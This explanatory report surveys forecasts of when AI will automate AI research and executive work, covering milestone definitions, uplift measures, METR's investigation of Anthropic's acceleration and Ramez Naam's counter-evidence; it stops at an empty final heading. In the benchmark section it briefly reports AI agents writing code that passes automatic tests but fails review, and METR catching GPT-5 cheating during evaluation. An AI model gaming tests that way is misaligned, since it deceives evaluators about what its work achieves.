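# Forecasting when AI will fully automate research and executive work

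## What is being forecast, and the terms the forecasts use

Forecasts of AI automation estimate when artificial intelligence will be able to do, without human help, all the work that some group of people does today. Research and executive work are especially hard to automate because both consist largely of deciding what to do next. Current forecasts range from 2027 to about the middle of the century, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. These forecasts come from AI companies, small research groups, academics who answer surveys, and traders on prediction markets. Most forecasters focus on research first because AI that can do AI research can help build its own successor, which may then speed up further progress. This process is known as recursive self-improvement.

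People call these estimates "timelines" even when they are forecasting different events. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, raised this problem in November 2026 by asking which event people mean. Some mean the first AI with a given ability. Others mean a visible effect on the physical world, the moment when humans are in practice out of the loop in AI research, or the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Two forecasters could therefore agree about every event of the next ten years and still give timelines five years apart.

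### Timelines as probabilities

A timeline is a probability distribution over dates: for each date, it gives the chance that the event will have happened by then. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a typical one in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). For the full automation of coding he put 10% on mid-2027 or earlier, 50% on mid-2032 or earlier and 90% on 2085 or earlier. (He has since moved much earlier, but the shape is instructive.)

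His median, the date with even odds of coming before or after, was mid-2032. His 80% interval, the range from the 10% date to the 90% date, ran from mid-2027 to 2085. Forty percentage points of probability fall in the five years before the median, or about 8 points a year, and the next forty are spread over more than fifty years, at less than 1 point a year. So the mode, the single most likely date, is early in the range and probably before the median. Most timelines are skewed this way, because an event can come much later than expected but only a little sooner.

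A scenario's dates are easily mistaken for median forecasts. Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and others published AI 2027, a dated story of an AI takeoff, in April 2025. Its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, as Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). By publication, Kokotajlo's median for the story's coding milestone was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030, according to the AI Futures Project.

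Many forecasts are also conditional. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, a choice it explains in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). This kind of forecast leaves out the chance that governments or companies deliberately slow development, so it will usually give an earlier date than an unconditional one.

### The measurement terms

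A time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The AI itself may need far less time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, popularized the measure. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

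A horizon also depends on the tasks used to measure it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's own suite, the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random inside AI companies. On those ratios, an AI with a ten-hour horizon on METR's suite would have a horizon of about 200 hours on the easily checked tasks and three to five hours on the randomly picked ones.

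Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of human labour. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Kokotajlo's central guess was that AI made software engineers at the leading companies about twice as fast. He guessed that uplift would be around 20 by the time a company could do without those engineers. People can therefore work several times faster with AI and still be hard for it to replace.

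AI-attributable acceleration is the factor by which overall AI progress runs faster because AI helps to produce it. It is smaller than the uplift because an engineer who writes code ten times as fast still has to wait just as long for the chips to finish an experiment. In METR's investigation inside Anthropic, published in November 2026, staff using the most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, while the company's capability scores were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the staff figures as very weak evidence because people had answered informal polls with little effort and an individual's gain does not carry over to the whole company, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported.

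METR also guessed that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which gives an AI-attributable acceleration of roughly 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reach the same number and warn that this acceleration is much more significant than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

Effective compute is the computation used to train a model, multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. If a company has 3.6 times as much computing power as last year and uses it 3.0 times as efficiently, its effective compute has grown 10.8-fold. The 3.6 and 3.0 figures are recent yearly growth rates that Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* takes from the research group Epoch AI.

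The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that at the start of 2026 the index drew on 37 benchmarks, the best model scored 154, and the top score was rising by about 15 points a year. The points have no natural unit, so the pace is what matters. The 1.9 above comes from Anthropic's internal version, the AECI. The AI Futures Project ties the index to effective compute by assuming that each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points.

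Research taste is skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. If two researchers have the same chips and programmers, the one with better taste learns more from each experiment. In the August update, Lifland's central estimate is that an experiment chosen by a top researcher is worth about four times as much as one chosen by a median researcher at the same company.

### Research and executive work

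A researcher at an AI company thinks of an idea, decides whether it is worth the limited computing time, writes the code, runs the experiment, reads the result and picks what to try next. The AI Futures Project divides this work into two skills, coding, which speeds up experiments, and research taste, which improves the choice of experiments. Its forecasts treat them separately because AI may acquire them at different speeds.

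An executive sets an organisation's goals, divides its money and people among them, hires and directs others, bargains with outsiders and answers for the results months or years later. Some of this overlaps with research, since choosing which line of work a laboratory should pursue next year takes research taste and also allocates a budget. But feedback on executive decisions is often slower and harder to interpret. An experiment often produces a number within days, while a decision to enter a new market may take two years to judge, and by then so much else has changed that nobody can tell what the decision itself contributed.

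That makes executive work hard to turn into a benchmark. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes the best attempts so far as odd experiments. One is a simulated vending-machine business, and the others are a real café and a real shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. A forecaster who knows only an AI's coding scores knows rather little about how well it can do executive work.

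### Why the events may lie years apart

"AI automates research and management" could describe at least three events. AI could take over AI research, science in general, or the running of organisations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) treats progress in AI capabilities, a technological explosion and an industrial explosion as separate stages, with good reason.

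On most accounts, AI research will be automated first. Nearly all of it happens on a computer, and the companies that want to automate it already own the code, the chips and the records of past experiments. Biology and materials science also need laboratories, where experiments must wait for cells to grow and samples to cure. Running an organisation requires people who will accept its instructions, and owners and courts who can hold someone responsible. An AI's skill at training other AIs does not by itself make any of this easier.

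Cotra makes a related distinction in Planned Obsolescence, between AI research and AI production, meaning the whole chain of chip factories, power stations and mines behind an AI system. She expects a short gap between automating the first and automating the second, because she thinks the systems that come out of automated AI research would learn new skills from far less data than today's, including the skills needed to operate robots and run factories. How persuasive this is depends on how far physical skills can be learned that way. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra argues that AI able to sustain itself without people is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never happen. They discuss humanoid robots and tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have but nobody has written down.

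The size of the gap is uncertain even for purely mental work. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, the transition from automated AI research to AI far beyond the best humans takes months. In others, progress stalls until more computing power is available. Using a forecast of automated AI research to predict automated management therefore requires an assumption about this transition, which can matter more than the date forecast for automated AI research.

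### The main milestones

The AI Futures Project no longer uses the term "artificial general intelligence" in its forecasts, because everyone defines it differently, and uses narrower milestones instead. An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is, roughly, an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human AI researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work, including executive work.

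To use these terms in a model, the AI Futures Project had to specify how much computing power the AI may use, because an AI that needs every chip a company owns to match a human would not replace anyone. The table gives the project's definitions from December 2025 and the work that each leaves to people.

| Milestone | Test | Computing power allowed | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | AI alone codes as productively as the company's human coders would without AI | 5% of the company's supply | Choosing research directions; running the company |
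| SAR | AI has the research taste of a staff in which everyone matches the top researcher, and also passes the AC test | 1% for research choices, 5% for coding | Other sciences; running organisations |
| TED-AI | After three months' preparation with a large technology company's resources, AI can fully automate 95% of US remote jobs | Half of US AI computing power to do any tenth of those jobs at once | Physical work |

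A SAR cannot arrive before an AC because it must also pass the AC test. That order is partly a matter of definition, and the underlying skills could develop in a different order. Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's August update, pointed to preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, at least on tasks with checkable answers. If those results hold up, coding could be the last skill AI needs to become a SAR.

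The wording of SAR has also shifted slightly. The December 2025 version compares the AI with the best researchers at one company, while the short description Lifland and colleagues gave in November 2026 compares it with the best in the world, which is a stricter standard if taken literally.

An AI could pass the TED-AI test by automating 95% of remote work and still fail at every chief executive's job, because chief executives hold a tiny share of all jobs. Cotra's definition of TED-AI in Planned Obsolescence covers executive work, because it requires a system that can outdo the top human expert in any field, including statecraft and entrepreneurship, at achieving ambitious, long-term goals with about the same time and money. Such a system is much harder to build than one that passes the 95% test, though both are called TED-AI.

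Some older or more distant milestones turn up in the same forecasts:

- A Superhuman Coder, the headline milestone of AI 2027, equals a company whose coders are all as good as its best one, each working 30 times as fast and copied 30 times. It demands much more than an AC.
- A Superintelligent AI Researcher stands twice as far above the top human researcher as that person stands above the median one.
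- Artificial superintelligence meets a similar standard in virtually all cognitive tasks, with a gap above the best human twice as large as the best human's lead over the median professional.

### Cotra's test, and why definitions move dates

Cotra counts AI research as fully automated if the leading AI company could fire its whole technical staff and its rate of progress on the relevant benchmarks would fall by less than 25%. She says in Planned Obsolescence that the 25% threshold is arbitrary. At the start of 2026, she thought that firing the staff would basically halt progress.

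The threshold is easiest to understand as one point on a longer scale. If every farmer stopped work today, the tractors would stand idle and output would fall by 100%. Cotra uses *adequacy* for the first point at which the loss would be less than 100%, because the machines could just barely keep going alone. *Parity* comes when removing the AI would hurt progress more than removing the people would. *Supremacy* comes when removing the people would help, as it already does in chess, where a human partner only holds the computer back.

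A company can pass parity and still depend heavily on its engineers. For example, a company that would lose 70% of its pace without its engineers and 80% without its AI has passed parity. The AC definition is a parity test applied only to coding. Cotra's 25% test is somewhat harder to meet than parity and covers all of AI research, so it comes later on her scale.

She argues that when a milestone is near, changing its definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Two extra years barely change a forecast of thirty years, but they triple a forecast of one. Her own rough guesses for AI research are a couple of years to adequacy, another couple to parity and up to one more to supremacy, so she could answer "two years" or "five years" without changing her view, depending on what the questioner meant by automation.

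No company will dismiss its technical staff to run the test, so forecasters have to infer the answer from uplift surveys, benchmark trends and similar indirect evidence. Cotra expects adequacy in particular to pass unnoticed, because nobody would hand research over to AI that could only just do it. The test also doesn't cover executive work, since it removes only the technical staff and leaves management in place. Cotra imagines people still setting broad goals, each requiring several person-years of research, for teams of thousands of AI agents.

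### A checklist for a usable milestone

Four questions remove most of the slack from a milestone.

- Who judges it? The evidence usually lies inside a company. METR's team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, and the company still removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, as Infobae reported. When Cotra read that report she concluded that Anthropic had apparently crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, a remark quoted by Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A milestone without a named judge can lead to years of argument about whether it has already happened.
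- At what cost, and how reliably? The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was more than ten times longer at 50% success than at 80%. A forecast that leaves out the success rate has left out an order of magnitude.
- Does the milestone require capability or deployment? AI models reached parity with industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic job tasks, while their effect on the economy stayed muted, as Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* notes. Epoch AI blames the benchmark for missing much of what a job involves. Slow adoption would produce the same pattern, which is why a milestone has to specify which of the two it is about.
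- May people still supervise? An AI that works for a month on goals set by a person passes some definitions of full automation and fails others.

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier described millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make this forecast specific enough to be proved wrong.

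Redwood Research thinks that employees of AI companies could fairly easily judge whether AI has automated AI research. Other kinds of work would be slower and messier to assess, particularly if the strongest models stay inside the companies. Amodei is unusually helpful about the cost of running the AI, since he says that the computers used for training could run the millions of copies. He gives no success rate. His description concerns capability, so the forecast could come true even if hardly anyone outside Anthropic used the system. It also allows for supervision, because the AI asks for clarification when it needs to, as a good employee would.

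Redwood Research infers three abilities from Amodei's text. The AI could advance AI research without human help at least about as fast as human labour does. It could do nearly all the remote scientific work of any single company in most fields. It could also do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs, though not all of them at once. The first ability is close to Cotra's test and the last is close to TED-AI, so Amodei's phrase covers most of the range between automated AI research and automated office work. His description includes some executive work, such as giving directions to humans and ordering materials, but doesn't mention allocating a budget or answering for a year's results.

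Redwood Research proposes to call Anthropic's forecast false if AI obviously has none of the three abilities at the start of July 2027. This is generous to Anthropic, since the forecast would not be called false if AI had automated AI research and nothing else. "We expect" suggests a probability above 50%, while other statements by the company sound closer to 25%. Redwood Research interpreted the forecast as about 50%. Its own estimate, in late 2025, was around 6%. Comparing the two estimates is useful only if they refer to the same event, and Redwood Research had to write most of Anthropic's definition itself to make that comparison possible.

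### History: from brain comparisons to fitted trends

The best-known forecast of the early 2020s was Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020. She estimated how much computation it might take to train an AI with human-level abilities, using five biological comparisons that ranged from the human brain to the whole of animal evolution, and when someone could afford that much effective compute. Her median fell around 2050 for "transformative AI", which she defined as having an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. That is a different event from those in today's forecasts. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Cotra and Davidson had both assumed that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew nearly 11-fold, mostly because algorithms improved much faster than expected.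 When John Crox put the observed rates into Davidson's model in 2025, the result was 2030, according to Astral Codex Ten. By then forecasters could calibrate against AI systems that did a measurable amount of real work, which was a better basis than the brain. The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 sets the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder by extrapolating METR's time horizons, and the version of August 2026 adds coding uplift and company revenue as alternative measures.

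## Measuring how far AI has already automated research

A forecast of automated research has to start with an estimate of how much research AI does now. The evidence is all indirect, and comes from benchmark scores, staff reports of their own productivity, logs of the work AI does inside companies, and controlled studies in which people do some tasks with AI and some without. Estimates range from AI making programmers slower to AI making researchers twelve times as productive. Much of that spread comes from measuring different things at different dates, and the biases are at least partly predictable.

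### Benchmark trends

A benchmark usually needs tasks that a computer can mark, and this favours the kind of work AI does best. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to verify. In a real workplace, it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may shift halfway through, and people can disagree about whether the work was good.

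Even in programming, passing the tests doesn't mean the work is good. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps) wrote code that often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. While evaluating GPT-5, METR also caught it cheating many times.

These problems make AI look better at research than it is, but saturation can hide improvement, because once a model solves nearly every task, a better model can't score much higher. METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, but Lee notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few remaining tasks could show the limit of its ability. By August 2026 Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability had saturated too, according to *Anthropic's August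 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's assessment of the dangers of its models.

A rising trend also doesn't show what caused it. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data that wasn't used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model can therefore speed up the trend even if AI did none of the research behind it.

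### What staff report about themselves

Anthropic's staff have reported increasingly large productivity gains over the past year. Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median productivity multiplier of 2 and a mean above 3. The LessWrong user wunan relayed those figures along with the suspicion that they were inflated. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in his own name, gives a median of 4 for March 2026. Staff using the later Claude Mythos 5 reported about 6, and by October the figure was 12 for the best internal model. The surveys covered different groups and used somewhat different questions, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the upward trend is clear.

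Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a fourfold productivity gain would mean Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work without AI but fit four hours of work, including meetings, into each hour. Redwood Research thinks a gain that large is very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, published just before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, estimated that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 a little later.

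Speed-up estimates are inflated partly because people use AI for things they would never have done by hand. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as diagramming how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, or redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. If AI does such a task in ten minutes instead of a week, the speed-up is enormous, but the benefit may be close to nothing. It helps to ask about the value of the work instead of the time saved, as a survey of 349 technical workers in METR's *Featured Research* did. The median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, though METR has doubts about even those figures.

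Surveys can also err in the reassuring direction. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, based partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR criticized the survey's sample size, coarse answer options and question framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's case relied substantially on evidence that the public could not see.

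### Controlled studies

A randomized trial avoids most of these problems. In early 2025, METR took tasks that open-source programmers needed to do anyway and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and outside experts expected a cut of 38–39%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, according to METR's summary on the mathematics site 3Blue1Brown, but the programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

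The slowdown is out of date because it came from early-2025 tools, and Kwa attributes part of the programmers' misjudgment to inexperience with AI. The gap between their perceived and measured speed is more useful today. They overestimated their speed by a factor of roughly 1.4, and if Anthropic's staff did the same, their figure of 12 would fall to about 8. That is still far above any other figure in this section, so misjudged speed can't fully explain the difference. Low-value tasks and the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to run presumably account for part of the rest.

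METR (2026) ran the experiment again with newer tools, but programmers held back the tasks on which AI would have helped most, and many of AI's keenest users probably stayed out altogether, because they did not want to risk having to work without it. METR therefore considers its new estimate a likely lower bound. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, but it concluded from interviews that programmers' higher expectations of AI were the main cause of these gaps. Clean experiments therefore become harder to run as AI improves, because fewer people are willing to join a control group.

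### Counting code and counting tasks

Logs don't depend on anyone's memory. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day into the company's shared software as they had in 2021–2024. That doesn't amount to 8 times as much research, and Kwa tried to work out what the increase does imply.

His simplest model treats research output as a product of two inputs, code and everything else:

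research output = code^β × everything else^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If they spent half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

A natural objection is that code may be useless without more of everything else. Economists express this with the elasticity of substitution, which is low when two inputs are needed together, like left and right shoes, and high when one can replace the other. Kwa varied the elasticity and found that the answer hardly moves:

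| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1.0 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3.0 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Each row has to reproduce the same eightfold increase in code. In the top row, researchers have cut their coding time from 50% to 17%, so AI must have made each remaining hour about 23 times as productive. This frees a great deal of time for other work. In the bottom row they code almost all day, so a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough. The two effects nearly cancel. (They do so because 8 happens to be close to e², about 7.4, where the result stops depending on the elasticity, at least to a first approximation. With a different increase in code, the elasticity would matter more.)

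The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa fixed at 0.5 because that was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. The formula gives 1.9 when β is 0.3 and 4.3 when β is 0.7.

Kwa also worries that a line of code today may be worth less than one in 2023. If AI speeds up routine code more than delicate code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same work. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for this with a middling value of 1.83 would reduce Anthropic's increase in code to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. But code per person was already 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and then rose to 5.8 and 8.0 times in the next two quarters. Wordier code therefore probably explains only a small part of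 the later rise. Researchers may also write more code because it has become fun.

Kwa estimates the uplift at about 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. He thinks even an uplift of 2.83 would make overall progress only about 1.8 times as fast, because research also needs chips.

Anthropic also tracks how much of the work AI does on its own. Its R&D Automation Index has six levels, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people oversee it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and no area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

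The share rose from 1% to 26% in six months, but it is a poor measure of how important the work is. If that 26% used to take 26% of researchers' time and now takes none, and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast, because people would still have to do the remaining 74%. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with that 74%, or smaller, if AI leads mainly on routine tasks. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to judge AI-generated work, and other companies have no standard method for publishing comparable figures.

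### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 combines most of these kinds of evidence. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff examined benchmark results for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, headcount, spending on AI agents, counts of code, and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews, according to a commentary by Zvi that quotes much of METR's text. Anthropic declined a few requests for data.

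The central result is that the AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that ratio, an index that used to rise by 15 points a year would now rise by about 28. METR itself thinks that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. This range is wider because it includes uncertainty that a trend fitted to benchmark scores can't capture.

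Outsiders would have had trouble seeing this. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Zvi remarks that with only the public models to go on, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes the newest models, as Infobae reported. (That 1.7 is the total acceleration. It only happens to match the AI-attributable figure that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's report.)

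The AECI may also miss gains that matter especially for research. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the index, or about a month's progress. Yet it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Zvi guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and neglected its general skills. But Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview despite being newer, so a gap of a few points may not mean much.

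It is harder to establish how much of the acceleration is due to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Compute growing at its old rate can explain continued progress, but can't easily explain why progress sped up. METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration is very uncertain, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If the total acceleration were 1.3 and AI's share still 80%, the AI-attributable acceleration would be only 1.24. If the total were 3, it would be 2.6. A forecaster should probably use that whole range.

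uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, contains METR's list of ways in which it could be wrong. It may have overestimated the acceleration if it gave too little weight to causes other than AI, to the AECI's preference for checkable tasks, or to reasons why Anthropic's growth in 2023–2025 was unusually slow. It may have underestimated it because some growth rates have recently risen further, and because the AECI has at times grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

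People still run the research, and staff told METR that AI speeds it up mainly by assisting them, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress in the next twelve months. It has little confidence in that finding, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

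The public can check very little of this because of the evidence Anthropic removed. McCandlish said publishing what drives the speed-up would risk giving other companies a roadmap. The evidence might not have settled the argument anyway. METR says that much of it has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to fit it together.

There are still some reasons to take METR's judgment seriously. According to Zvi, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR had thought one would be surprising because research runs into diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power, so the evidence had to persuade people who were initially skeptical. METR also takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to their models. Anthropic's incentives are mixed. Its plan to sell shares to the public in November was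 a reason to make its progress look fast, but its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down, which made looking fast less desirable.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public, writing in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR reviewed both the public and private versions and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration at the time (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). In his 5 November statement, McCandlish promised the company's own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where Anthropic stands against the thresholds in its safety policy (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

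### Naam's case from real work at OpenAI and Google

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from data that two of Anthropic's competitors have published. He doesn't deny that Anthropic has sped up, but he attributes much of the publicly visible speedup to Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

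Naam's main argument concerns task length. In September 2026, OpenAI published figures on how often AI succeeded at internal research tasks of various lengths each month from January to July. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini Argon model. OpenAI extended its series in November, with more detail and a revised method. From these charts, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

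On METR's benchmark, by contrast, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about 4 hours in early 2026. Newer models have no reliable measured horizon, so forecasters estimate one from the ECI, using the rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. Naam calculates that these estimates are 33 times the length he finds at OpenAI and 41 times the length he finds at Google. The original AI 2027 scenario is off by a factor of more than 100.

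He adds that the gap is growing. From June to October, the 80% task length inside OpenAI rose far more slowly than AI 2027 or the extended METR trend would predict. He thinks forecasters built reasonable models when they had no real-world data, but now that they have some, they should put it ahead of the models.

### Whether both can be true

METR measured how quickly one company's models improve. Naam measured the length of the tasks AI can finish at two other companies. A laboratory could double its pace even if its AI is reliable only on short tasks. A researcher who hands over twenty 16-minute tasks a day has delegated more than five hours of work, even if she still has to check the results and decide what comes next. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that the gains come mainly from assistance.

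The gap in task length is also smaller than it looks. METR times its tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer would need, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's figures reflect the time its own specialists would take, this difference could explain up to a factor of ten of the 33, leaving a factor of about three. Redwood Research's two- or threefold reduction for tasks picked at random inside AI companies would account for most of that. A gap of this size was therefore more or less predictable, although the match is close enough to be suspicious and the corrections may overlap (Redwood Research's also applies to 50% success, while Naam uses 80%).

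With an 80% threshold, tasks that nobody could do also count against AI. If 15% of requests are too ambiguous to complete or fail because a tool breaks, AI has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 20% are like that, even a perfect AI only just reaches 80%. Naam has already raised OpenAI's number to allow for such failures, but the size of the adjustment is a judgment call.

His evidence on growth is harder to dismiss. If benchmark tasks were always 33 times as long as equivalent real ones, both lengths would still double at the same speed, so a constant ratio wouldn't explain slower growth inside OpenAI. The slower growth might mean that companies are getting better at benchmarks faster than at research, or that staff keep giving AI harder work. A one-hour task that someone delegates in October may be vaguer than one she delegated in June, because she has learned to trust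 the AI with more. Four months of data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI could do so by giving each new model the same sample of old tasks.

The two findings are compatible as descriptions of late 2026. METR's is the better guide to how fast AI research is moving now, and Naam's to how much of it still depends on people. Naam also has the advantage that readers can look at the data he uses. But the findings lead to different forecasts. Someone who extrapolates from the doubled pace will expect researchers to become unnecessary much sooner than someone who extrapolates from the task lengths inside OpenAI.

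### Science outside AI

Nearly all of this evidence comes from AI companies studying their own work. For other fields, METR compared time-horizon trends on nine benchmarks covering scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving. It found rates of improvement broadly similar to the seven-month doubling in its original study of software. This is some evidence that AI's scientific skills are improving along with its coding.

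Benchmark questions have known answers, but in most sciences, finding out whether an answer is right is a large part of the work. A computer can check a formal proof, but a chemist with a promising molecule has to make it and test it. Suppose a biologist spends 30% of a project reading, analysing data and writing, and the rest waiting on experiments. AI that did the 30% instantly would let her finish about 1.4 times as many projects in the same time. To speed her up further, it would have to choose experiments so well that she needed fewer of them, or run the laboratory itself.

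In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk assessment, METR concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields. It based this partly on its own evaluations and partly on the lack of public reports of the model doing so. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, which the finding does not cover. Still, a doubling in the pace of AI research is weak evidence about the pace of biology research.

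### The measures side by side

The biases below are judgments about each number as a measure of how far AI has automated research at the leading companies.

| Measure | Latest value | Likely direction of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's AECI relative to its earlier rate | 1.9 times, October 2026 | Too high if gains on checkable tasks don't carry over or early growth was unusually slow; too low if the index misses research skills |
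| AI's share of that acceleration | About 80%, October 2026 | Unclear; rests on evidence that Anthropic removed |
| Productivity that Anthropic's staff report | About 12 times, October 2026 | Much too high |
| Change in value of work that 349 technical workers report | 1.4 to 2 times, early 2026 | Probably too high |
| Code merged per Anthropic contributor | 8 times the 2021–2024 level, second quarter of 2026 | Much too high |
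| Researcher uplift that Kwa infers from that code | About 2.5 times | Too high if AI code is long-winded; too low if AI also helps with other work |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that AI leads | 26%, August 2026 | Probably too high, if AI leads mainly on routine tasks |
| 80% time horizon on METR's tasks | About 4 hours, Claude Mythos Preview, early 2026 | Too high for everyday research; too low for the newest models |
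| 80% task length on real work | 16 minutes at OpenAI after Naam's adjustment, 9 minutes at Google | Too low if staff delegate ever harder tasks |
| Time programmers took with AI in METR's trial | 19% longer, early 2025 | Out of date, so too pessimistic about current AI |

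## Measuring how far AI can do executive work

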